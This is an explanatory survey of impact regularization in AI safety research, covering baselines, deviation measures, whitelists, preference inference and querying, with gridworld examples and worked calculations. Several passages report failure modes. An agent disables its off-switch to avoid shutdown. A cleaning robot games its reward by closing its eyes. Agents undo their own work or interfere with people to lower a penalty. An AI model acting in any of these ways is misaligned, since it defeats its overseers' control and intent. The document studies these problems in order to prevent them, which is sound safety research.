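# Impact regularization in AI safety, and the case for ranking it above robustness research

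## What impact regularization is and the problem it answers

Impact regularization is a method in AI safety for discouraging an artificial agent from changing the world more than its task requires. The designer subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward, and the penalty grows with the agent's effect on its surroundings. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates the need for it with a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room. A vase of water stands in the direct path, and the robot will probably knock it over, because going around takes longer and the reward has no term for vases. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such side effect. An impact penalty is meant to cover the ones left off the list.

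Some researchers, including Andrew Critch, value work on such side effects more than work on robustness, which tries to keep a system reliable when conditions differ from those in training. Whether they are right depends partly on how well an impact penalty can limit side effects and partly on what robustness research achieves.

### Agents, states and rewards

Most of this literature uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical score. A state describes the agent's environment at one moment, such as where a robot stands, where a box is, and whether a vase is whole. At each time step the agent takes an action, such as moving one square north, and the environment moves to a new state, sometimes partly at random. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The reward is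 a number that the designer attaches to states or actions, and training searches for the policy that collects the most reward over time.

*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes this set-up with a set of states S, a set of actions A and a transition rule T, which gives the probability of each next state once the agent has acted. It also assumes that one of the actions, written ∅, is to do nothing. Many definitions of impact depend on this assumption because they compare what happened after the agent acted with what would have happened had it done nothing.

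Suppose, for illustration, that the designer gives 10 points for a delivered box and subtracts 1 point for every move. The straight route, through the vase, takes 4 moves and earns 6 points, while the route around it takes 6 moves and earns 4, so the best policy breaks the vase. Designers often create the same incentive to hurry by discounting later rewards instead of penalizing each move. *Impact Regularization*, an entry on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion of this topic has taken place, describes a robot that makes a huge mess as it sprints across a room because its later rewards are discounted.

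Amodei and colleagues point out that a reward covering only one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives the others no weight. An agent maximizing that reward will therefore cause a major disruption elsewhere if doing so brings even a tiny gain on its task.

### The part of the reward that nobody writes down

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits a designer's ideal reward into a task part, R_task, and an environment part, R_env. The task part covers the job itself, such as whether a box has reached the far wall. The environment part covers how the agent should behave in the room, whatever its job is.

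The split resembles the frame problem in artificial intelligence, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. Someone who describes an action in formal logic has to state both what the action changes and what it leaves alone. Moving a box does not repaint the walls, but a reasoning program cannot draw that conclusion from a description that covers only the box. Lindner and colleagues, who credit Rohin Shah and others with the comparison, note that the designer of a reward also has to decide both what should change and what should stay the same. One common response to the frame problem is to assume by default that things stay as they were unless there is a reason to think otherwise. An impact penalty turns a similar default into an incentive, so the agent leaves things as they are unless the task gives it enough reason to change them.

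R_env is the harder part to write. Designers build an agent to solve a particular problem, so considerations that bear on the problem come to mind easily. R_env has to cover everything else that might go wrong, including in situations the designer has never imagined, and any outcome it omits counts as zero. It also needs more terms as the agent becomes more capable. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) considers the goal "cure this person's cancer". A weak system would look for compounds that attack cancer cells, but a very powerful one could also satisfy the wording by killing the patient and destroying every cell in her body. As the system's power grew, the designer would have to keep adding clauses, first against killing, then against imprisoning people, then against reducing their happiness or freedom. *Low impact*, an article on the AI alignment explainer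 site Arbital, adds that such a blacklist offers no protection once the system gains the ability to affect something that isn't on it.

The penalty is a substitute for the missing R_env. It rests on the empirical assumption that a large unplanned change is more likely to make things worse than better, because people have already arranged much of their surroundings to suit themselves. This seems right for homes and offices. The assumption is weaker where the present state of affairs is bad, and the penalty gives the wrong answer where people would welcome the effect. Amodei and colleagues describe avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, meaning harms that fall on others, and they see no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. The crude version is attractive because it may be simpler. Naiff and Goel hope that "low impact" is an easier objective to give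 a machine than the full range of human values, though it is disputed whether anyone can define impact without bringing those values back in.

Another argument for impact regularization is that one good solution could work for many machines. Amodei and colleagues infer that side effects may be more similar across tasks than the tasks themselves are. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs, but both should avoid knocking over furniture.

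### The general formula

In statistics and machine learning, a regularizer is an extra term that a designer adds to an objective in order to discourage certain solutions, for instance needlessly complicated ones. An impact regularizer discourages solutions that change a great deal. Lindner and colleagues give a formula that covers most of the proposals in the literature:

R(sₜ) = R_spec(sₜ) − λ · d(sₜ, b(s₀, sₜ₋₁, t))

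Here sₜ is the state at time t, and R_spec is the specified reward, meaning whatever the designer managed to write down about the task and the environment. The rest is the impact penalty, which involves three design choices.

- The baseline, b, is the state with which the formula compares the actual one. The designer computes it either from the starting state s₀ and the time elapsed, or from the state one step earlier, sₜ₋₁. This choice decides which changes count as the agent's doing.
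- The deviation measure, d, turns the difference between the actual state and the baseline into a number. It decides how much each change matters, for example whether a broken vase counts for more than a chair out of place.
- The penalty weight, λ, is zero or greater and decides how much task reward the agent should give up to avoid a given amount of impact.

In the example of the robot and the vase, the baseline could be the room as it would be if the robot had stayed still, with the box unmoved and the vase whole. The deviation measure could count the objects whose condition differs from the baseline, with the penalty applied once, at the end. The straight route would then have a deviation of 2 (box and vase), the way round would have 1 (the box alone), and standing still would have 0.

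| Plan | Specified reward | Deviation | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 3 | Total at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the vase | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Round the vase | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At λ = 1 the penalty is too weak, and the robot still breaks the vase. At λ = 3 it goes around the vase. At λ = 5 it does nothing, because this crude measure counts moving the box, which is the robot's task, as another disturbance. The useful range lies between 2 and 4. If the designer had excluded the box from the measure, any weight above 2 would have worked. A flaw in the deviation measure can therefore make λ hard to set, and tuning λ will not necessarily remove the flaw.

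Naiff and Goel list one more requirement, which is implicit in the formula. The agent needs a model of the world good enough to predict what an action will do. Lifting a finger may alter the weather months later, but no agent could plan around that, and a penalty that counted such effects would penalize every action. Naiff and Goel therefore want a measure of impact to include only predictable effects.

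### Side effects, reward hacking and accidents during learning

Here, a side effect is a change the agent causes that its task did not call for. It is negative if people would object to it. Two other kinds of failure can look much the same to an observer.

In reward hacking, the agent scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Amodei and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that is rewarded for not seeing any mess, and so closes its eyes. Here the task is described wrongly, whereas in the vase example the description is fine and the trouble is everything it leaves out. The difference matters because an impact penalty may not help when the task is described wrongly. A robot that closes its eyes disturbs the office less than one that cleans it, so a penalty on change would, if anything, favour closing them.

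Accidents during exploration come from the learning process. A learning agent has to try actions whose results it does not yet know, so a robot experimenting with ways to mop might put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Lindner and colleagues distinguish these accidents from harm caused by the reward with a thought experiment in which an oracle gives the designer the best possible policy for the reward as written. The vase would still break under that policy, so the reward is at fault. Accidents like the one with the mop would disappear, because the robot would no longer need to experiment.

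Usage varies on the boundary between side effects and reward hacking. Lindner and colleagues count an agent that exploits a flaw in a video game as a case of side effects, since the designer failed to anticipate it. Amodei and colleagues would class the same behaviour as reward hacking. Their narrower usage of "side effects" is more helpful for judging impact penalties, because it separates a failure that a penalty might prevent from one that it might encourage. Amodei and colleagues list robustness as a separate problem. Their example is a robot that learned to use harsh cleaning materials on factory floors and then does harm with them in an office. They do not rank the problems.

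### Where the idea came from

The idea began with worries about machines far more powerful than a cleaning robot. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong (2012) asked LessWrong readers to help define an AI that would do a small job and otherwise leave the universe alone. In his set-up, a "master" AI has a single action, which is to write the program for a "disciple" AI. The program travels down a wire, where a random event occasionally erases it. The world in which the program is erased serves as the baseline, and the penalty measures how far the expected future with the disciple differs from it. The job is to make paperclips, and the score stops rising at a thousand, so extreme efforts would bring no further gain.

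Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about AI risk for years, objected in the comments. He argued that every act causes small disturbances that grow, and that an AI with a huge penalty to minimise over the whole world would use a great deal of power to cancel them. Another commenter replied that the AI can always do nothing. If the task is worth at most 1 point, no plan with a penalty above 1 is worth carrying out. The arithmetic is sound, but the reply works only if the penalty is defined so that it exceeds 1 for every dangerous plan and still leaves some useful plan with a positive total.

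A 2013 follow-up, *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, wrote the objective as a utility U minus a penalty R and mentioned that the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the same idea "domesticity". Armstrong and Levinstein then wrote it as U = u − μR, where u is the score for the task and μ corresponds to λ. They kept u bounded and R unbounded, for the reason raised in the 2012 comments, and took as their baseline a world in which nobody ever succeeded in switching the AI on. Their manuscript is dated 2015 but appeared publicly in 2017.

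Yudkowsky came to the subject through work on AI systems with limited tasks. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities, that carries out orders of limited scope and does not pursue long-term aims of its own. Such a system might be easier to make safe, but a limited order does not by itself limit the consequences. In a related article, *task goal*, a broomstick is instructed to fill a cauldron at least 90% full with at least 95% probability. It could do this and still flood the workshop. Low impact is therefore one of the subproblems of building a task-limited system. Yudkowsky (2016) reported in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* that, by the spring of 2016, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, and related organisations had become more interested in sponsoring technical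 work on such subproblems.

Amodei and colleagues, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, brought the problem into mainstream machine learning later that year. They cited Armstrong's 2012 post but set superintelligence aside because they thought extreme scenarios invite imprecise speculation. They suggested an impact regularizer as one of several ways to minimize side effects, along with learning a penalty from many different tasks and modelling the interests of people nearby. They also proposed an experiment in which an agent pursues a simple goal, such as moving a block, in a room full of vases that are rearranged every episode. The experiment would test whether the agent learns to avoid the vases without being explicitly told to.

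## What counts as an impact, and whether it can be measured without human values

Researchers disagree about what the deviation measure should track. It could track the amount of physical change, the options that have disappeared, or the change in someone's ability to get what they want. The choice affects whether a designer can define impact without first describing everything people care about.

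### Three definitions of impact

The most literal definition treats impact as the distance between two outcomes. In Arbital's version, π₀ is the policy of doing nothing, and the impact of any other policy π is:

impact(π) = E[‖(o | π) − (o | π₀)‖]

Here o | π is the outcome if the agent follows π, the double bars stand for a distance, and E is the average over all possible random outcomes. The distance could be the total movement of all particles. A more practical version is a weighted sum of the changes in a large number of variables, such as air pressure and stock prices.

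A distance is the same in both directions, so an agent that catches a falling vase has as much measured impact as one that breaks a vase that would have stayed whole. In both cases, the outcome differs from the baseline by one vase. *Worrying about the Vase*, a 2018 LessWrong post by Alex Turner (under the pen name TurnTrout), who later proposed one of the main impact measures, lists this among the faults of distance measures. Another fault is that particle distance isn't limited to the Earth, so random effects elsewhere in the universe would dominate the total.

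Defining impact as lost options removes the symmetry. The designer counts the states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but no longer can. Suppose that a robot can stand in three places and a vase is either whole or broken, which makes six states. Moving around removes no states, because the robot can move back. Breaking the vase removes the three states in which it is whole, while catching a falling vase removes none. Relative reachability, which a later section describes, builds on this idea. The count still depends on how the designer describes a state. TurnTrout points out that entropy may prevent the universe from ever returning to exactly the same configuration, so if states were described at the level of particles, almost any action would destroy options. Someone therefore has to decide which differences to ignore, such as a slight change in the air of a room whose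 furniture is the same.

The third definition measures impact relative to a person with some goal. Let V(s) be the best result she can expect to achieve starting from state s. The impact on her of an event that changes s into s′ is then V(s′) − V(s). *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019), part of a sequence of posts called "Reframing Impact", argues for this view. Under this definition, an impact requires some physical difference, but many physical differences have no impact. Rearranging stars that nobody can ever reach would be an enormous physical change, but it would matter to no one. Losing one's keys can ruin a day, though it moves only a few grams of metal. A $20,000 bonus would be just as big a deal to a person who had no idea what anything was made of.

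These examples are good evidence about what people mean when they call something a big deal, but weaker evidence about what a machine's penalty should measure, because penalizing a crude count of physical changes might still prevent many of the events that people mind. The definition also refers to a person's goals, so a designer who adopts it is already relying on human values. Turner later developed attainable utility preservation (AUP), which is meant to avoid this by measuring how well the agent itself could pursue other goals.

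In 2017, Armstrong also distinguished low impact from low side effects. Suppose the temperature of Venus rises by one degree while an AI works on a cure for cancer. Someone who wants to avoid harmful side effects would accept this, since people would gladly accept a warmer Venus in exchange for the cure. Someone who wants low impact should treat it as a disaster, because only an immensely powerful AI could affect something so distant and massive, so its containment must have failed. The baselines also differ. A low-impact agent can match its baseline by doing nothing, whereas an agent with low side effects aims for a world without cancer and without terrible consequences. It may be unable to reach that world, and would then have to accept some deviations from it to reduce others. For example, it might take control of everyone's brains because that brings all the other variables closer to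 the target.

Low impact in Armstrong's sense is a test of whether the AI is contained. It requires little knowledge of what people value, whereas avoiding harmful side effects requires much more. Much of the argument about whether impact can be value-free depends on which of these two goals a designer wants to achieve.

### The simple-core argument

Yudkowsky's case for a value-free measure, as it appears on Arbital, has five steps.

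1. An action does harm by changing some of the world's variables in a way that makes things worse.
2. Which variables matter, and which changes to them are bad, depends on human values. No short rule settles the question, and the answer is easy to get wrong.
3. Teaching a machine a list of bad effects would therefore take a great deal of instruction, and a single omission could be catastrophic.
4. "Have few effects" singles out no particular variables, so it may have a simple core that a machine can learn from a manageable amount of training.
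5. An agent that has few effects of any kind will also have few bad ones.

A concept has a simple core if a short rule accounts for nearly all the correct judgements about what it covers. "Even number" has one, but "weed" does not, because whether a plant is a weed depends on what the gardener wants. Proponents of impact regularization hope that "side effect" is more like "even number".

The fourth step is the least secure, and Yudkowsky offers it only as a hope. The obvious rule, to affect as few variables as possible, fails because every action slightly affects everything and so receives the maximum penalty. Because every plan receives the same penalty, their ranking doesn't change, and the agent behaves as though there were no penalty. This failure might also appear late. A system with a simple model of its surroundings would see few causal links and behave well in training, but the penalty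 would stop restraining it once it understood physics better.

Measuring distance instead of counting variables avoids the problem, as long as the measure gives sensible results whether the system models the world as atoms, quarks or pieces on a chessboard. Arbital concedes that this is far from trivial. However, the argument only requires low impact to be much simpler than human values, so it can still be fairly complex. A machine might learn the concept from examples even if nobody can define it, though Yudkowsky finds that more nerve-racking than using a definition that has survived years of scrutiny.

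### Pink cars, a cancer cure and a nuclear plant

Yudkowsky tests the idea on tasks that have large consequences even when they go well. Suppose the task is to paint all cars pink. If the agent uses ordinary paint, the light reflecting from the cars changes, and people gasp and ask what has happened. Nobody wants the agent to prevent this reaction by obscuring people's vision. But the agent could instead use pink machines that copy themselves, which might continue after the last car is done and consume some bystanders.

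A cure for cancer has large effects. Patients notice that they are well, hospitals lose income, and the world's population rises higher than it otherwise would have. An impact penalty should allow all of this. Shutting down a nuclear power plant may have smaller effects overall, but if the shutdown releases radiation, the penalty should count the release heavily.

None of the three definitions sorts these cases correctly on its own. A successful cure would probably score worse than a small leak on physical change, because millions of extra people alter far more of the world. Counting lost options would catch land that stays contaminated for decades, but it would also count permanent changes that people want, such as the eradication of a disease. Measuring changes in people's abilities comes closest to sorting the cases as intended. But a hospital owner who loses income is still worse off,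 and someone has to decide how much his loss counts against the patients' gain.

One possible fix is to exempt everything that follows from completing the task. This allows the rise in population, but it also allows the replicating machines, since their replication follows from the painting. Yudkowsky considers a narrower exemption that still doesn't refer to human values. A designer could exempt only the consequences that most ways of doing the task have in common and penalize the rest. Most ways of painting a car pink lead its owner to notice, but very few lead to runaway replication, so only the replication would be penalized.

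It is unclear how to count the ways of doing a task, and the nuclear plant example raises a deeper problem. If most methods of shutting the plant down released some radiation, the exemption would cover a typical release, but people would want the agent to err on the side of releasing none. They would want this because radiation is bad for them, and the exemption was supposed to work without that kind of information.

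### The dispute over value-neutrality

These cases lead to the objection to the simple-core argument. A useful agent must be allowed to cause the consequences people want from its task, and it must avoid the others. If the only way to distinguish them is to ask which are acceptable, the designer must still specify human values, and low impact is not as simple as the argument claims.

Lindner and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a more ordinary example, in which an AI system runs a chemical plant. Its reward is proportional to the plant's production rate, and its impact penalty is proportional to the mass of waste released, compared with a plant that is not running. Several reactions can make the product, and each produces different waste.

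No penalty weight solves the problem. Suppose one reaction yields 100 units of reward and 10 kilograms of toxic waste, and another yields 100 units of reward and 40 kilograms of oxygen. With a penalty of λ per kilogram, the toxic reaction scores 100 − 10λ and the harmless one 100 − 40λ. The harmless reaction scores lower than the toxic one at every λ above zero, so the system never chooses it. Once λ exceeds 10, shutting down the plant scores best.

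The penalty would also discourage positive effects, such as removing carbon dioxide from the air at no cost. Lindner and colleagues conclude that a deviation measure has to reflect whether an effect is negative, neutral or positive as well as how large it is. A designer could build this into the measure by choosing suitable value functions, but these would have to be accurate across all the states the system might reach, and designers make mistakes in them for the same reasons they make mistakes in the original reward.

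The objection succeeds against any measure that ignores values completely and still has to permit useful work, but it does not show that the designer must supply a full account of human values. In the chemical plant, it would be enough to add the fact that oxygen is harmless. Yudkowsky similarly replies that a given task may have only a few large consequences that people want to allow. Once the operators have approved these, such as patients feeling healthier and more people being alive and using resources, the agent can minimize all other effects.

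His fallback relies even less on the measure. The system would list the effects of its plan in order of size and show the largest to its operators, who would use their own values to decide which are acceptable. Lindner and colleagues similarly propose treating a high penalty as a signal that the designer should give feedback. The fallback would work well in the chemical plant, where an operator could see both kinds of waste and choose the oxygen. But the largest effects are not always the most harmful. A few grams of a potent poison would rank low on a list ordered by mass, so the measure must be good enough that the operators see every effect people would consider large.

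The stricter notion of low impact still has some appeal for a system that nobody trusts. An alarm that goes off whenever Venus warms up can be built without specifying whether people would like a warmer Venus. The designer has to specify human values when the system is meant to do something substantial.

### Listing what the agent may change

One way to give an agent limited information about human values is a whitelist, a list of permitted changes. A gap in a whitelist usually only makes the agent avoid something harmless, whereas a gap in a blacklist can let it do harm. TurnTrout proposed a whitelisting scheme in 2018. The agent assigns probabilities to what each object it sees might be, and it is penalized in proportion to how much its actions shift those probabilities, unless the change is on the list. If a blow takes an object from 95% likely to be a vase to 5%, the penalty is proportional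 to the 0.9 shift in probability. The designer builds the list by showing the agent examples of acceptable changes. Each entry permits a change in only one direction, so the agent can be allowed to repair a vase and still be penalized for breaking one.

TurnTrout tested agents on 100 randomly generated gridworlds (small worlds made of squares), rewarding them for reaching a goal square quickly, with no explicit penalty for breaking things. An agent using a standard learning algorithm broke over 80 vases. The agent with the whitelist completed every world without a side effect, at levels of sensor noise he considered reasonable. The agent received noisy object labels from the simulation, so the test does not show that a robot could recognize the objects itself.

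TurnTrout also describes damage that a list of object types misses. Passing a strong magnet over a hard drive destroys the data, but the penalty is zero because the object is still a hard drive. The scheme can also fail if the agent changes how it divides the world into objects. A penalty for breaking a tiled floor may no longer apply once the agent sees the floor as separate tiles, any of which it can remove without turning it into something else.

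### Learning what people mind

Other researchers accept that human values are necessary and try to learn them with little effort. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) treats the state in which people have left their surroundings as evidence of what they want. If a fragile vase stands intact in the middle of a busy room, the people who live there have probably taken care not to break it.

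Their method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, models a person, Alice, who acted in the environment for some number of steps before the robot arrived. For each reward function Alice might have had, it computes the probability that her behaviour would have produced the state the robot finds, summing over all the histories that could have led there. It assumes that she tends to choose better actions, and does so more reliably when more is at stake. It then selects the reward function that makes the observed state most probable and combines it with the reward the designer specified.

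Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times, and a person indifferent to the vase would walk through it on half of all crossings. If Alice were indifferent, the vase would have survived with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. If she wanted to keep it, it would almost certainly have survived. An intact vase is therefore roughly 1,000 times more likely if she cares about it than if she does not. If the vase had stood in a corner that she never passed, it would have survived either way, and the robot would learn nothing about whether she cares.

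Shah and colleagues compared the method with three alternatives in six gridworld settings. In all of them the robot knew where Alice had started.

| Setting | Specified reward only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the robot's path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
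| Apples to harvest, no stated task | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, reward mentions the train | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, reward omits the train | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase that Alice never passed | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

With a penalty for any change, the robot breaks the moving train to keep it in one place. The battery settings test whether the robot can recognize a welcome side effect. Both penalties count using up a battery as damage, so the robot lets the train run out of power when the stated reward omits the train. With the inference method, the robot infers that Alice wants the train to run, because one of the two batteries is gone and the train is still running.

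Shah and colleagues designed these settings to display the method's properties, so five successes out of six are weak evidence of how often it would work elsewhere. They would expect the one failure, because Alice never needed to avoid the distant vase. When they made the robot uncertain about where Alice had started, it considered routes that passed the vase and learned to avoid the vase.

The method needs no new input from the people whose preferences it infers, but the designer has to supply a lot of information. Shah and colleagues gave the robot the rules by which its environment changes and a list of the features that might matter. Without the rules, the robot could not tell what Alice had arranged from what would have been there anyway. The method also cannot detect preferences that are satisfied without human effort. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but they did not put it there,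 so the robot would not infer that they care about it. Shah and colleagues consider this limitation minor for household robots but potentially important for more capable systems.

A robot can also ask a person which features of its environment it may change. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides these features into free (the robot may change them), locked (it may not) and unknown. The robot treats every unknown feature as locked until a person tells it otherwise. This is cautious, but it may force the robot to take a longer route.

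To ask the person fewer questions, the robot first discards features that it would never have reason to change, whatever the answers to its other questions. It then uses minimax regret, choosing the question that minimizes how much worse off it could be than if it had asked the best alternative. Suppose it can ask about only one feature, and that permission to dirty a carpet would save 6 minutes while permission to open a door would save 4. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that it may not dirty the carpet but could have opened the door, so it loses 4 minutes. If it asks about the door, it could lose 6 minutes in the same way, so it should ask about the carpet.

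Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials on a 6 × 6 grid with ten carpets in random positions. The robot usually incurred a penalty for crossing bare floor but none for crossing carpets, and there was always a safe route that avoided them. Their algorithm found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, with much less computation. Its advantage over the best existing heuristic was largest when all ten carpets mattered and the robot could ask about four of them.

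*Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) considers a robot that starts without a plan it knows to be safe. The robot asks one question at a time until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists, in which case it stops and tells the person. In the paper's worked example, two routes both require permission to change the same feature, which the robot has a 50% chance of getting. Each route also requires permission to change a feature of its own, which the robot has a 60% chance of getting. Asking about the shared feature first takes 1.7 questions on average, because a refusal rules out both routes, compared with 2.24 when the robot starts with one of the likelier permissions.

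People only have to answer a few yes-or-no questions, but the robot must already have the right features in its model and describe them in terms that people understand. If its model of the room doesn't include the vase, it will never ask about the vase.

In the most demanding method, the agent learns a separate penalty from continuing feedback. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, a 2021 survey by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, describes a version they proposed in 2020. The agent begins with no knowledge of its side effects. A person or another source of feedback penalizes it in proportion to the severity of its side effects, and it learns a second reward function from these penalties. The designer leaves the original reward unchanged and sets a slack, the amount of task performance the agent may give up. The agent then looks for the plan with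 the smallest side-effect penalty within that slack.

In one of the survey's examples, a driverless car speeds through puddles and soaks pedestrians. If the fastest trip takes 20 minutes and the slack is 2 minutes, the car can slow down for puddles as long as it arrives within 22 minutes. If avoiding every splash would take 25 minutes, the car will still splash some people. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore advise against using the method where side effects threaten safety. Its advantage is that it can reduce harm even when no plan avoids that harm entirely. In that situation, the question-asking robot of Zhang and colleagues would stop work.

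Feedback of this kind is expensive to collect, and it may arrive late or reflect the biases of whoever gives it. If it comes only after deployment, it can't prevent the first accident. The survey mentions a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, a problem that emerged only after such machines came into use in Asia. A penalty learned from feedback could help prevent another such accident. An impact penalty is supposed to work without waiting for one, but the vacuum had mistaken the woman's hair for dust, so a penalty on change would have done nothing unless the machine could tell the two apart.

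## The baseline: what the agent's effect is compared with

An impact penalty should apply if the robot breaks a vase, but not if a visitor does. The baseline has to separate these two cases, and researchers have mainly considered three ways of choosing it.

- The starting-state baseline is s₀, the state of the environment when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the state the environment would have reached by time t if the agent had done nothing since the start.
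- The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the environment would be in at time t if the agent had acted as it did until t − 1 and then done nothing for one step.

In a room where nothing moves unless the robot moves it, the starting-state and inaction baselines are the same. They differ once there are clocks, pets or other people in the room. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, point out that each baseline makes an assumption about how people have arranged the agent's surroundings. The starting-state baseline assumes that people have already put things where they want them. The inaction baseline assumes that they have set processes going that will turn out well if left alone. The stepwise baseline allows for people who keep adjusting those processes in response to what the agent does.

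### Interfering with what other people do

The starting-state baseline gives an agent a reason to prevent changes that people cause. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated this in a gridworld version of a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. The belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and taking the dish off the belt on the way doesn't slow it down. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so an agent penalized for losing access to that state has a reason to take the dish away.

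Krakovna and colleagues scored each agent from 0 (it took the sushi) to 1 (it left the sushi alone). With the starting-state baseline, agents using relative reachability or a measure based on attainable utility scored 0. With either of the other baselines, they scored close to 1. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, so a penalty with the starting-state baseline was worse than none. Turner and colleagues found the same fault in another gridworld, where an agent with that baseline went out of its way to block a pallet that was moving towards a person.

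*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives a formal test for interference. The designer removes the task reward, leaving only the side-effect term, and checks whether any policy scores higher than the default policy, such as doing nothing. If one does, the agent has an incentive to interfere. In the sushi restaurant, an agent with the starting-state baseline scores higher by taking the dish. An agent with the inaction baseline matches that baseline when it does nothing, so its penalty is zero and no other policy can score higher.

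This reasoning assumes that the same actions always have the same results. Suppose instead that a visitor knocks over a vase on 10% of visits. The agent should leave the visitor alone then, and it should not break the vase itself on the other 90%. An average over all visits cannot express this, because the agent would have to know what was going to happen on this particular visit. A simulator can replay the same random events with the agent standing still, but Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation.

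### Undoing the task to lower the penalty

The inaction baseline has a different fault. It compares the world with one in which the agent did nothing, so even changes the designer wanted add to the penalty. The agent can then lower its penalty by undoing its own work, which is a form of offsetting.

In the standard example, a vase is on a conveyor belt and will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 1 for taking the vase off the belt. In the baseline, the agent does nothing and the vase breaks. Suppose 20 steps remain and the penalty is 0.1 for each step on which the world differs from the baseline. For simplicity, a vase on the belt counts as matching the baseline, since it will break anyway.

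If the agent leaves the vase safe, the world differs from the baseline on all 20 steps, and the total is 1 − 20 × 0.1 = −1. If it puts the vase back after one step, the total is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The best plan is therefore to collect the reward and let the vase break. This is true however weak the penalty is, because with any penalty p above zero per step, putting the vase back earns 1 − p, which is more than the 1 − 20p for leaving it safe.

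Experiments by Krakovna and colleagues support this. They tested eight versions of the penalty in a 20-step episode, trying eight weights between 0.1 and 300 for each version and keeping the one that worked best. With the inaction baseline, five of the eight versions still led the agent to put the vase back, and a sixth sometimes did. The other two penalized only irreversible changes. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so those agents had no penalty to offset.

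The stepwise baseline removes the incentive in another way. On the step when the agent rescues the vase, the result is compared with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing on that step, so it receives the 0.1 penalty. On the next step the vase is already safe and would stay safe if the agent did nothing, so the penalty for the rescue applies only once and the total is 0.9. Putting the vase back would be another change and bring a second penalty, reducing the total to 0.8. All eight versions performed well in the vase test with this baseline.

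### Rollouts for delayed effects

A stepwise comparison that covers a single step misses any harm that takes longer to appear. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later. Right after the action, the vase is intact in both the actual state and the baseline. When the vase does break, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing on that step, so the baseline includes the breakage and the agent is never penalized for it.

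The usual solution is an inaction rollout, a simulation of what happens if the agent does nothing from now on. The designer compares a rollout from the actual state with one from the baseline state. The vase breaks after two steps in the first rollout but survives in the second, so the penalty applies to the action that put it on the belt. Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at one later moment, which is easy to compute but misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every future step k and give each step the weight (1 − γ)γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 and breaking a vase immediately adds a penalty of 1, breaking it two steps later adds 0.9² = 0.81.

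Using rollouts can greatly change the penalty and the agent's behavior. Turner and colleagues consider an agent that will be shut down after two steps unless it disables its off-switch. Suppose the penalty is the change in how long the agent could stay on, discounted by a factor of 0.996 per step, as in their experiments. If the agent waits one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so a one-step comparison gives a penalty of only 1. Comparing with actual shutdown gives a penalty of 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. In their experiments, the agent that used the one-step comparison disabled the switch, while a planning agent that compared rollouts did not.

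The method needs a model good enough to simulate the environment, and the rollout can misrepresent what the agent will do. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps. In the rollout, the agent does nothing after leaving the ground, so it cannot prepare for its landing, and the penalty may include a fall that would never happen.

### The open door

Offsetting is sometimes what people want. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent opens the front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent should close the door, which offsets an effect of opening it.

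With the stepwise baseline, the agent has no reason to prevent the vase from breaking after it opens the door. The rollout from the open door includes the broken vase, so the agent incurs the penalty when it opens the door, whatever it does next. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break by default, so walking away adds no further penalty.

Suppose that reaching the shop earns a reward of 1, the time lost closing the door subtracts 0.05, and the trip continues for five steps after the vase breaks. The penalty is again 0.1, applied for each step of difference under the inaction baseline or once for each change under the stepwise baseline. Only the vase counts towards the penalty.

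| Plan | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue the vase from the belt and leave it safe | −1 | 0.9 |
| Rescue the vase, then put it back | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Go to the shop and leave the door open | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Go to the shop and close the door | 0.95 | 0.75 |

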